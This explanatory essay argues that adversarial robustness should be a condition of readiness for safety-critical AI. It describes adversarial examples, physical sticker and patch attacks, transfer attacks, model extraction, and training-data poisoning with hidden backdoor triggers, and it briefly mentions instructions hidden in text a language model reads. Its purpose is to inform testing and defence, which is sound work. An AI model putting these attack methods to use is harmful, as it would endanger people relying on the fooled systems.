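# Adversarial robustness as a condition of readiness for safety-critical AI

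## Adversarial inputs, safety-critical systems and readiness levels

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving acceptably when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most of what researchers know about it comes from laboratory work on image classifiers, which grew rapidly after 2013. Engineers who build aircraft, vehicles and medical equipment have an older practice, the readiness assessment, which is a structured judgement of whether a technology is mature enough for its next stage of development or for use in the field. The two developed separately, and an AI component can meet the usual readiness criteria without anyone having tried to fool it. Whether the criteria should allow this matters most in safety-critical systems, where a wrong output can hurt someone.

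### Safety-critical systems

A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines safety in nearly the same terms, as the extent to which a system's behaviour avoids causing or contributing to such harm.

A car's sign reader finds signs in camera images and passes them to the software that controls speed and braking. If it reports a stop sign as a speed limit, the car may drive into a junction without slowing. An airborne collision-avoidance system uses the positions and speeds of nearby aircraft to advise the pilot to climb or descend, and if the advice is wrong, anyone who could notice has only seconds to do so. The harm is slower when a diagnostic device misses a tumour in a scan. The error delays treatment, and months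 may pass before a doctor discovers it.

Whether a system is safety-critical depends on its use. The same image classifier that reads road signs for a car could sort holiday photographs, where it would not be safety-critical. A wrong output from one component does not necessarily cause an accident. A car's map may already contain the stop sign that the classifier misreads, and a pilot may see the aircraft that a detection system misses.

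### How an adversarial input works

An adversarial input is one chosen or altered to make an AI system behave wrongly. The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method, which treats the search for a damaging input as an optimisation problem and uses the model's gradients to guide it.

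Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 paper they posted openly four years later. Such a detector scores each file and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The attacker works out which small change to the file would lower the score fastest, makes it, and repeats. The possible changes are limited because removing content from a PDF is not feasible, and adding content can shift several of the measured features together. The detectors were still easy to evade, and Biggio and colleagues concluded that ordinary performance tests cannot reliably assess security.

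The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), gave the phenomenon its usual name, "adversarial examples", in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network choose that label. For every picture they tried, they found a change that worked. In a set of 64 pictures altered so that a well-known network labelled them "ostrich", the average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

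*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such a small change matters that needs only multiplication and addition. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adding the results. Each weight has size 0.01, and some are positive and some negative. Every input is then changed by 0.03.

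An attacker who knows the weights raises each input whose weight is positive and lowers each input whose weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way:

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.3

Suppose instead that a coin toss decides the direction of each change. Each input still moves the score by 0.0003, but the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

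√1,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 ≈ 0.0095

The two disturbances are the same size at every input, but one moves the score about 32 times as far as the other. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the number of inputs. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and for equal weights the ratio would be close to 390.

Suppose the score for some input lies 0.2 above the threshold at which the answer changes. If a test team added random noise of this size a million times, the largest shift in the score would almost certainly stay below 0.06, and the team would record a million passes. An attacker would need only one attempt to change the answer.

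Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits. When they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by its weight, the error rate rose to 99%, though people can still read the altered digits.

The arithmetic is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they too behave in a largely linear way, but this claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test on networks that divide the input space into regions, with an exactly linear output inside each region. If the linear explanation were right, a picture and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries than a path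 in a random direction. The worked example is therefore a poor guide to what happens inside a deep network.

Experiments on networks show directly that chosen changes cause far more errors than random ones, so this finding does not depend on that dispute. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits until its test error was 1.64%. Chosen changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training digit. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5% errors. In a further trial, noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly.

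Training on random noise fails for the same reason as testing with it. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of adversarial digits. Versions trained with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise made almost no difference. Training on adversarial digits cut the error to 17.9%, though this was against one quick attack, and stronger ones exist. A readiness test that adds random noise to the inputs, however long it runs, does not replace one in which someone searches for the worst case.

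### From altered pixels to printed patches

These early attacks changed image files. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign normally has no access to those files but can alter the sign itself. According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the first physical demonstration came in 2016, when a group printed altered pictures and photographed the prints, and sceptics soon replied that such attacks would fail under realistic changes of viewpoint.

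Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to answer that objection. They searched for a single pattern that would fool the classifier across many photographs of a stop sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light. They confined the pattern to patches that resembled graffiti and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. With the resulting handful of black and white stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the label the attackers wanted in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. In one case it read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

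Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifiers themselves and tested them on images already cropped to the sign. A car first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that such attacks did not yet work on detectors, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to a widely used one.

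In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a conspicuous, brightly patterned sticker to make a classifier output one chosen label wherever the sticker appeared. They optimised it over random background pictures, positions, sizes and rotations. A classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence once the sticker lay beside the banana. The attacker need not know the scene in advance, and anyone can print the design from a file. However, the patch had to be considerably larger to work reliably on a model that had not been used to design it, and against a commercial phone app it worked only when it filled a good part of the picture. *AdvScene* (2026) adds that a patch is fixed once it is in place, so its effect varies with the camera's distance and path and with the pose of the object.

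Patches also stretch the definition of an adversarial example. Much of the theory still concerns small changes that a person would not notice, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example that way, but a patch such as a toaster sticker is plainly visible. For safety-critical systems, the useful definition includes visible changes, because a person's ability to spot a sticker does not protect a car when nobody is watching the road.

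### Neighbouring problems

Adversarial robustness differs from robustness to fog, glare, a dirty lens or a kind of road missing from the training data, which Owotogbe and colleagues call non-adversarial robustness. They stress that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. Unlike fog, the attack in the worked example is designed using the model's weights. A sign reader that works through a winter of snow and spray may therefore still fail when four stickers are placed on a sign. A model hardened against tiny pixel changes may also do badly in snow, so a prototype needs both kinds of test.

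Attacks also differ in when they happen. Vassilev and colleagues use *evasion* for attacks that alter the input to a finished model, such as the stop-sign stickers and the doctored PDFs. In *poisoning*, the attacker interferes with training, for example by adding false or mislabelled examples to the data. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field's first ten years, treats both as optimisation problems for the attacker, but they require different checks. Crude poisoning degrades the whole model, so ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A *backdoor* is harder to detect. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them a false label, and the model learns to produce that label whenever the mark appears. Normal test images don't contain the mark, so accuracy on them may not reveal the backdoor.

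A backdoor attack requires control of both the training data and the input at the time of use, while evasion requires control of only the input. A model trained on untampered data is therefore still vulnerable to evasion. Checking where the data came from helps against poisoning but does not prevent evasion attacks such as the altered stop sign.

### What a readiness level records

The usual measure of a technology's maturity is its technology readiness level (TRL). A NASA researcher devised the first version of the scale in 1974 with seven levels, and NASA formally defined them in 1989. The scale now has nine levels. The table summarizes NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

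| Level | What the developers have shown | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | Published research |
| 2 | An idea for an application | Paper studies, first experiments on synthetic data |
| 3 | Proof of concept for the critical functions | Laboratory and simulation |
| 4 | Components working together in a rough assembly | Laboratory |
| 5 | Components working with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
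| 6 | A prototype of the system or a subsystem | Relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype of the system | Operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test | Intended operating conditions |
| 9 | The finished system in service | Actual missions |

A relevant environment reproduces the conditions that matter for the technology, and an operational environment is where the technology will actually be used. For the sign reader, a relevant environment might be a test track with real signs and artificial rain, and an operational one a public road. The prototype stage covers levels 6 and 7, where a working version is demonstrated in a relevant or operational environment. The boundaries are slightly inconsistent. NASA's heading for level 6 reads "operational", but the description beneath it reads "relevant", as does the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness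 Levels*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Maturity* scale also counts level 8 as a prototype.

Large projects pass through stage gates, where managers use readiness levels as evidence when deciding whether to commit more money. The GAO, which audits US government programmes for Congress, says in its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) that the question at such a gate is whether a technology is developed enough to build into a system without too much risk. Assessors first identify the critical technologies, which are new or used in a new way and which the system cannot do without. They then compare the test evidence for each with the levels. A technology typically moves from exploration into a formal development programme at level 6 or above. In American defence procurement, this step has had legal force. A 2009 Department of Defense handbook cites a statute that required an official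 to certify, before a major programme passed the gate called Milestone B, that its technology had worked in a relevant environment.

The assessment identifies immature technologies so that someone can plan how to deal with them. It does not assign a level of risk to a project, as GAO points out, or judge whether the system will meet its performance goals.

No entry in NASA's table refers to an attacker. To leave level 6 or level 7, developers must document test performance that agrees with their analytical predictions, but if they never predicted how the system would behave under attack, they can meet this requirement without testing it. Under NASA's description, level 7 software must have most of its bugs removed, but a classifier that reads a stickered stop sign as a speed limit has no bug in that sense, because its code runs as written. An assessor could insist that the operational environment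 includes hostile people, which would be hard to dispute for a weapon, but the scale does not require assessors to consider them.

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, note that technology readiness levels were designed mainly for hardware and emphasise technical integration. Mechanical parts tend to fail in repeatable ways, so engineers can learn a good deal about later performance from a demonstration under realistic conditions. An AI model, they argue, can reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. The scale records where a technology has worked, but not attempts to break it. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025), the Pentagon added a separate scale of human readiness in August 2025 because it had no comparable measure for the people who would use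 the technology. Several groups, including Browne and Bailey, have proposed readiness scales for AI.

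## Why readiness might depend on adversarial robustness

The case for making adversarial robustness a condition of readiness rests on four premises:

1. Anyone who declares a system ready claims that it will work within tolerable risk in its intended environment.
2. That environment may contain people who gain from its failure.
3. Tests on ordinary or randomly disturbed inputs reveal little about inputs that such people choose.
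4. Some of the resulting failures are dangerous, and nothing else in the system catches them.

Assessors who accept all four premises need results from both ordinary and adversarial tests before they can declare a system ready. The argument does not apply to systems that have no opponents or that have other safeguards.

### What a declaration of readiness claims

Strictly, a technology readiness level records where a prototype has worked, not how risky the technology is, so it means less than the argument requires. But few managers would build a technology into a system unless they believed it would work in use.

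Browne and Bailey include the stronger claim in their proposed readiness scale for military AI. One of its five criteria is "justified confidence", which they define as evidence-based assurance that a system will do its job reliably and within acceptable risk. They want decision-makers to ask whether an error rate of, for example, 5% is tolerable for the intended use. That rate might be tolerable for software that only makes recommendations but not for software that controls a weapon.

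The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) quotes a January 2023 US defence directive that calls for testing autonomous weapons in "realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) point out that technology moving from civilian to military use has often met dependability requirements as strict as the military's, but its developers did not plan for an enemy, so someone still has to work out what to add, test or harden. Navigation software that is ready for surveying farmland could therefore be unready for war.

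### Deception of systems in use

Spammers and malware authors have tried to evade automatic filters for decades, so deployed AI does attract opponents. There is less evidence of attacks on systems whose failure can injure someone. The two best-known cases are the tyres Russia laid on its aircraft, apparently to confuse missiles that recognise targets by image, and the traffic cones protesters put on robotaxis to immobilise them.

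In autumn 2023 satellite images showed tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. Ukraine was also acquiring missiles that find their target with an infrared camera in the last stage of flight. Some missiles of this kind compare the camera's view with stored images, and tyres might spoil the match. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, confirmed this explanation in 2024. She said that many computer vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above once it has tyres on its wings. But Business Insider noted that she had not specifically mentioned the Russian examples. Her remark supports the idea that tyres can confuse computer vision, but it is weak evidence of what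 the Russian air force intended.

Even less is known about whether the tyres worked. When they first appeared, The War Zone described their efficacy as unknown. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones, and its video showed them flying around aircraft, some with tyres on them. The attack doesn't show whether tyres would fool an image-matching missile, because people helped to fly the drones, and a pilot may recognise a bomber that the missile would not. An Associated Press report carried by This Is Tucson says an operator and AI piloted the drones jointly, with the AI following a planned route if the signal dropped. Forces News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that experienced pilots guided the 117 drones remotely. The experts in the Associated Press report also suggested a second possible purpose for the tyres, which was to give the aircraft some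 primitive physical protection.

The intent behind the traffic cones is much clearer, because the people responsible published instructions. In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group of San Francisco activists, urged people to place a cone gently on the hood of an empty robotaxi, as Fortune (2023) reported. The group was protesting ahead of a decision by California regulators on whether Waymo and Cruise could expand their services. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes a car that switched on its flashing lights and stopped, and attributes dozens of such incidents to the group. The car normally stays there until someone removes the cone. Neither company explained why this works, though Mission Local reported that the cars treat cones as signs of an emergency.

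If so, the cars may have seen the cones correctly. A cone usually means that the road ahead is closed, so stopping is a sensible response. But the cars behaved wrongly, because they stood still in the street with no hazard ahead. An assessor who tested only whether the cars could recognise a cone would have passed them.

Traffic cones can still stop robotaxis. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that a man in Denver has stopped Waymo cars with his own Toyota and with cones, and thrown eggs at them, around 30 times since the service opened in September 2026. As of 3 December, prosecutors had not charged him. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that the man's car is registered to a company that provides cars for drivers at Lyft, a competitor, but his motive is unknown. Only the cones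 could count as deception, because a car that stops behind a parked Toyota has made no mistake.

These cases show that people do exploit AI systems in public, with everyday objects and no technical knowledge. None of the reports describes an injury caused by the deception.

### Chosen inputs and random ones

The linear example in the previous section showed why a model can pass a million tests with random noise and still fail on an attacker's first attempt. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) add that learned models can fail in ways unlike earlier human or software failures, and that measuring error on examples held out from training may not reveal these failures.

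There is some evidence on the other side. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer, 2019) presents theory and experiments suggesting that errors under random noise and errors under small adversarial changes come from the same weakness, and proposes judging defences by their error rate in noise. The linear example is consistent with this. With noise ten times as strong, about 2% of the trials would have failed, and an engineer who knew that the model was linear could have calculated the size of the smallest damaging change from that figure.

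Noise tests are therefore useful when the noise is strong enough to cause errors and the tester measures how often they occur. A clean record under weak noise is uninformative. The link also concerns small changes spread over the whole input, so it gives no reason to expect noise tests to predict what happens when someone puts a sticker on a sign, tyres on a wing or a cone on a hood.

### Failures that nothing else catches

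A critic can still reply that good engineers do not rely on one component. Gilmer and colleagues point out that stop signs blow over, that some junctions are missing signs, and that pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. Sign detectors also make ordinary mistakes. Designers of self-driving cars must therefore build control systems that stay safe when the detector is wrong, and such systems might also stay safe when someone has deliberately fooled it.

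Safeguards designed for accidental errors can fail against deliberate ones. If a sign reader randomly misses a stop sign in 5% of camera frames, a car can compensate by braking when any one of ten frames shows the sign. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing the sign in all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers produced the wrong label in 84.8% of frames from a moving car. At that rate, the car would miss the sign in all ten frames on about 19% of approaches (0.848¹⁰). Both probabilities are too low, because successive frames resemble each other and real errors therefore cluster.

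An opponent can also exploit a safeguard. A robotaxi usually responds to trouble by stopping, which prevents collisions but can leave a passenger stranded. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who blocked a car in San Francisco by standing in front of it while one asked the passenger for her number. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports a vandalism incident that left another passenger helpless and in grave danger. The car should not drive at people who block it, but an assessor who scored every stop as a safe outcome would miss this kind of harm.

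If developers rely on safeguards such as a map, a second sensor or an emergency stop to contain a fooled component, the assessor should test whether those safeguards hold when someone is trying to defeat them.

### The objection from simpler attacks

The best-known objection to adversarial testing is that real attackers do not behave like researchers. Gilmer and colleagues considered someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Designing a subtle sticker for the road sign takes effort and expertise, and the sticker may not work on the model in the car. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The attacker could also cover the sign with a bag or a picture of a different sign.

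More than fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who starts from a randomly drawn example and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Real attackers usually have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers don't mind.

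In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) used evidence from practice to reach a similar conclusion, that attackers use simple tactics and security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. They also examined a commercial detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, the vast majority of which were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found decades-old evasion techniques.

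In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. For network intrusion detection systems, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that the most practical attacks are blind changes that require neither gradients nor queries.

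This evidence is a strong reason not to test only a classifier's response to invisible pixel changes, because such a test reveals little about what is likely to happen to a stop sign. But none of the four premises involves gradients or invisibility. Traffic cones are about as simple as an attack can be, and they are adversarial inputs because someone chose them to make a system misbehave. Simple attacks strengthen the argument because more people can carry them out, so assessors should start with them.

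The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone must recognise an attack before a database can list it, and investigators might mistake a crash caused by a subtle sticker for an ordinary error. Apruzzese and colleagues leave open whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the closing slide of their presentation.

If attackers choose the easiest method that achieves their goal, their choice can change when that method stops working. For example, if a car uses its map to stop at a junction whose sign has fallen, knocking the sign over gains the attacker nothing, and a more elaborate deception becomes worth the effort. This is a reason to include harder attacks later in the assessment, at least for systems with capable opponents.

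### Two further objections

Some critics say that no one knows how to build a fully robust model, so the condition would block every system. The history of proposed defences supports the first claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports breaking seven of the nine defences it examined from a single leading conference. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported. The National Academies consider it intractable to test a model against every trigger that could activate a backdoor.

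The second half follows only if the condition demands perfection. Browne and Bailey concede that complete confidence is impossible and ask for justification, meaning documented testing and a clear understanding of the system's limits. Such a condition would require a specified level of performance against a specified attacker, and some systems could meet it. Its value would depend heavily on the level and attacker chosen, because any system looks robust against a weak enough attacker. The broken defences also suggest that developers' own figures are not enough and that someone else should try to overcome the defence.

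The other objection is that ordinary errors do more harm than attacks. This is probably true for robotaxis. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven past ramp closures into construction sites. A passenger in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) said that his car went through the cones, which activists had previously used to stop these cars, and then sped up. No attacker was involved. KQED reports that San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 cases in six months of self-driving cars obstructing rescue operations. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found similar disruption and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though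 the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving.

A developer with a fixed budget might make a sign reader resist invisible changes but misread more ordinary signs. That would be a bad trade, as Gilmer and colleagues also note, so ordinary accuracy needs its own requirement. But the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to their future frequency. Fog does not become more common because a car handles it badly, whereas an attack that works can spread in a video within days and may work on every car that runs the same software.

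### Necessary or sufficient, model or system

The dispute is about whether adversarial robustness is necessary for readiness, meaning that a system cannot be ready without it. Robustness alone is clearly not enough. A self-driving car that no adversarial sticker could fool might still drive into a construction site, and an attacker with a stolen password does not need to fool the model. The National Academies warn that such traditional attacks on software and networks often matter more than attacks on the AI itself.

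The answer also depends on whether the model or the whole system has to be robust. Researchers usually test the model and call it robust if it still classifies enough altered test examples correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that it is unclear how this standard applies to real deployments. A condition on the system would instead limit how often an attacker can cause harm, whichever component prevents the harm. Three examples show how much the two conditions can differ.

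In a sealed factory cell, a camera and a classifier guide a robot arm that sorts metal parts. A fence surrounds the cell, and a switch cuts the power when anyone opens the gate. Outsiders cannot show the camera anything, and the National Academies call limiting access the first line of defence. If someone did fool the classifier, the arm would put a part in the wrong bin, but nobody would be inside the fence to get hurt. This robot can therefore be safe without a robust model, and the assessor should test the gate, the switch and the network connection. Robustness would become necessary if the owner replaced the fence with a camera that uses AI to detect people, because their safety would then depend on a model.

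Some people could gain from a false result from a diagnostic device, for instance to support an insurance claim. If a clinician checks every output by reading the scan independently, a change too small to see should not mislead them, and the device can be ready with a fragile model. But a clinician with many scans to read may accept the device's output without checking it. Browne and Bailey note that military operators have sometimes placed blind faith in automation, and Gilmer and colleagues describe a guard who does not bother to compare a visitor's face with the picture that a recognition system returns. The assessor should give clinicians some altered scans during normal work and count how many errors they catch. If they miss too many, the developers must either improve the check or make the model robust.

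**A drone flown against an enemy** is certain to face an opponent, who controls much of what its camera sees. Network security doesn't help, since the enemy can alter the scene without touching the drone. At Engels-2, according to The War Zone, Russian forces also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac. A drone that attacks the wrong object may kill people who have nothing to do with the war, so the system must be adversarially robust. If the drone selects its target by vision alone, the model must be robust too, because nothing else would catch its error. If a human confirms each target, the model could be held to a weaker requirement, though the doubts about the clinician apply here too. Moore noted that if it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise planes with tyres on them, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

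## The attacker a readiness test should assume

A robustness result applies only to the kind of attacker the testers imitated. A sign reader that still works when a teenager spray-paints a sign may fail against an engineer who has a copy of its model. An assessor therefore has to describe the attacker before the test begins. Security engineers call this description a threat model.

### Goal, knowledge, access and budget

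A threat model for a readiness test should state four things:

- the goal, meaning what the attacker wants the system to do
- the knowledge the attacker has of the model, its training data and its defences
- the access, meaning what the attacker can observe or change
- the budget of time and money

Once these four are settled, someone can check the claim that "the sign reader is robust." For example, the attacker might want the car to run a stop sign, know nothing about the model, be able to put stickers on the sign, and have a week and $500. The developers could then claim that this attacker will succeed on fewer than 1 in 100 approaches.

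Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into three groups. In an integrity violation, the model gives a wrong answer that suits the attacker. In an availability breakdown, users cannot get an answer in time. A collision-avoidance system that answers late may be as dangerous as one that answers wrongly, so a test that records only accuracy is incomplete. In a privacy compromise, the attacker learns something confidential about the model or its training data. This rarely injures anyone directly, but it can make a later attack easier.

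When testers define the attacker's goal, they should also specify whether the attacker needs a particular error or would accept any of several. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign does not care whether the sign reader reports a speed limit or an advertisement. If the testers count only the trials in which it reports a 45 mph limit, they will underestimate the danger.

In the taxonomy, an attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or may be able to query the model and see its answers. Some attackers can contribute training examples but cannot choose the labels. Model extraction, in which the attacker tries to copy the model, can work through queries alone. For language models, the taxonomy also includes attackers who hide instructions in text the model reads.

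An attacker's budget can decide the result, though the taxonomy has no heading for it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent attacks that rely only on a model's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Someone with a sign reader on a workbench could make that many in under three hours, at one picture every ten seconds. In Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the scoring formula for a test programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, does account for budget. The attacking team scores higher when an attack takes less time and money to produce.

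### Eight points of attack

One of Bastian's slides shows eight points where an attacker could interfere with an AI-enabled battlefield system, from its sensors to the model in the field. Most of these points exist in civilian systems too.

1. The scene from which training data come. An enemy who expects reconnaissance flights could set out decoys, so that the model later learns from misleading pictures.
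2. The sensors. A bright light shone into a camera can spoil its images.
3. The link between the sensors and the data store. The camera works properly, but the developers receive something other than what it recorded.
4. The stored data. An intruder in the database changes images or their labels before training.
5. The model. Someone with access to its files alters the parameters or substitutes another model.
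6. The live feed to the finished model. Interference delays the images or degrades their quality.
7. The model's answers. By sending inputs and studying the outputs, an attacker learns how the model works or reconstructs some of its training data.
8. The scene in which the system operates. The attacker places an adversarial patch there, or an object that sets off a backdoor planted earlier.

A laboratory test with patches covers only part of the eighth point. Attacks on the training scene, the stored data or the model's files may have finished before the assessor receives the prototype. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary computer break-ins to other taxonomies, but a readiness assessment has to consider them too, because an attacker could use a password to steal the model, then use the model to design a sticker that fools it.

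### How the attacker's knowledge changes the result

In a white-box test, the testers know everything about the model, including its training data and any defences. Few real attackers know that much, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that testers assume this knowledge mainly to test the system against the worst case. In a black-box test, the testers know little or nothing about the model, though they may be able to query it. In a grey-box test, they know something in between, and might know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

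An outsider who cannot query the model can still try a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, designs an attack against it and then uses that attack on the real target.

Suppose testers design 100 stickers using the sign reader's own model, and 80 work. They design another 100 using a substitute model, and 15 work. The 15% success rate is an estimate of what an outsider with a similar substitute could achieve today. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that found that transfer depends on the complexity of the substitute as well as the weakness of the target, so an attacker with a different substitute might do better. The outsider can also try several designs. If each has an independent 15% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Stickers designed on the same substitute probably tend to fail together, so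 the real chance would be lower, but still above 15%.

The white-box figure of 80% is closer to the worst case, though it still depends on how well the testers searched. A sticker that works proves that the weakness exists, but testers may fail to find one even when the weakness is there. An attacker who knows the model can also do everything an outsider can, so if a white-box test finds fewer failures than a transfer test, the white-box search was flawed. One possible cause is a defence that hides the model's gradients. Brink, van Stijn and colleagues point out in *Robustness of Machine Learning Systems* that attackers can get around such a defence by building a substitute model.

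Assessors should ask for the success rates of both white-box and transfer attacks. Even if transfer attacks rarely succeed, the system's safety depends on keeping its model secret unless white-box attacks rarely succeed too.

### Whether secrecy should count

Secrecy makes attacks harder. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker cannot extract an exact copy of a model through queries, and that extracting even a functionally equivalent one generally takes too much computation. But an attacker may not need a copy that good, because a substitute is useful if some of the attacks that work on it also work on the original. Developers can limit queries or look for suspicious ones, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around these measures.

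Models and the code around them can also leak. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. Former Tesla engineers were accused in 2019 of taking the code of the company's Autopilot driving system to a Chinese company, and researchers at the security company Wiz gained access to private models on Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing models.

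Anyone who buys a car or recovers a crashed drone may also have a copy of the model it runs. Encrypting the files helps, but the hardware can still leak information about the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the device running them.

Many developers also start from a published model and adapt it to their task. An attacker can download the same model and use it as a substitute for the adapted one. Compressing a model to fit a small device does not prevent this, because the compressed version keeps the original's vulnerabilities.

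Cryptographers have long designed ciphers assuming that the enemy knows everything except the key. If the key leaks, users can replace it quickly, but replacing a model may take months, as in Moore's example of planes with tyres on their wings.

Assessors should therefore treat secrecy only as a way to delay attackers. An assessor might accept a poor white-box result if the developers can show how they would notice a leak and how quickly they could replace the model or withdraw the system. A robotaxi company that keeps its cars in guarded depots and can recall them within an hour might meet this condition. A drone that the enemy will probably shoot down in its first week would not, so its assessor should rely on the white-box result.

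### Poisoning and hidden triggers

All these tests examine the finished model, and a model with a backdoor can pass them. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a face recogniser that was right on 98.34% of ordinary images but gave the attacker's chosen answer on 99.19% of images with the trigger. Another version required two triggers at once. The attack worked 99.95% of the time with both present but 1.2% of the time with only one, so a tester who guessed one of the triggers would have seen almost no sign of the backdoor.

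The trigger can also be an ordinary sight. *BadDreamer* (2026) poisoned a world model, which a self-driving system uses to predict how a scene will develop. The trigger, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, worked 86.2% of the time, measured by its effect on the planned driving. A rider in blue set off the same behaviour 24.6% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31.4%, so a tester might come across this weaker effect without recognising its cause.

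The attacker may need to control very little of the training data. In *CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on an object detector became reliable once about 0.9% of the training data was poisoned, and the detector's ordinary performance stayed stable. Attacks can be less effective when the trigger is a physical object. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), a trigger made of real traffic cones worked in 57 of 100 images from closed roads, less often than in simulation.

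Assessors can search a finished model for backdoors, but not reliably. Reese and colleagues summarise TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency. Its testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams wrote software to identify those. The early models read traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Some detectors checked a model's parameters for statistical oddities. Others searched for a pattern that changed the model's answers, in order to reconstruct the trigger, and this generally worked better on larger models.

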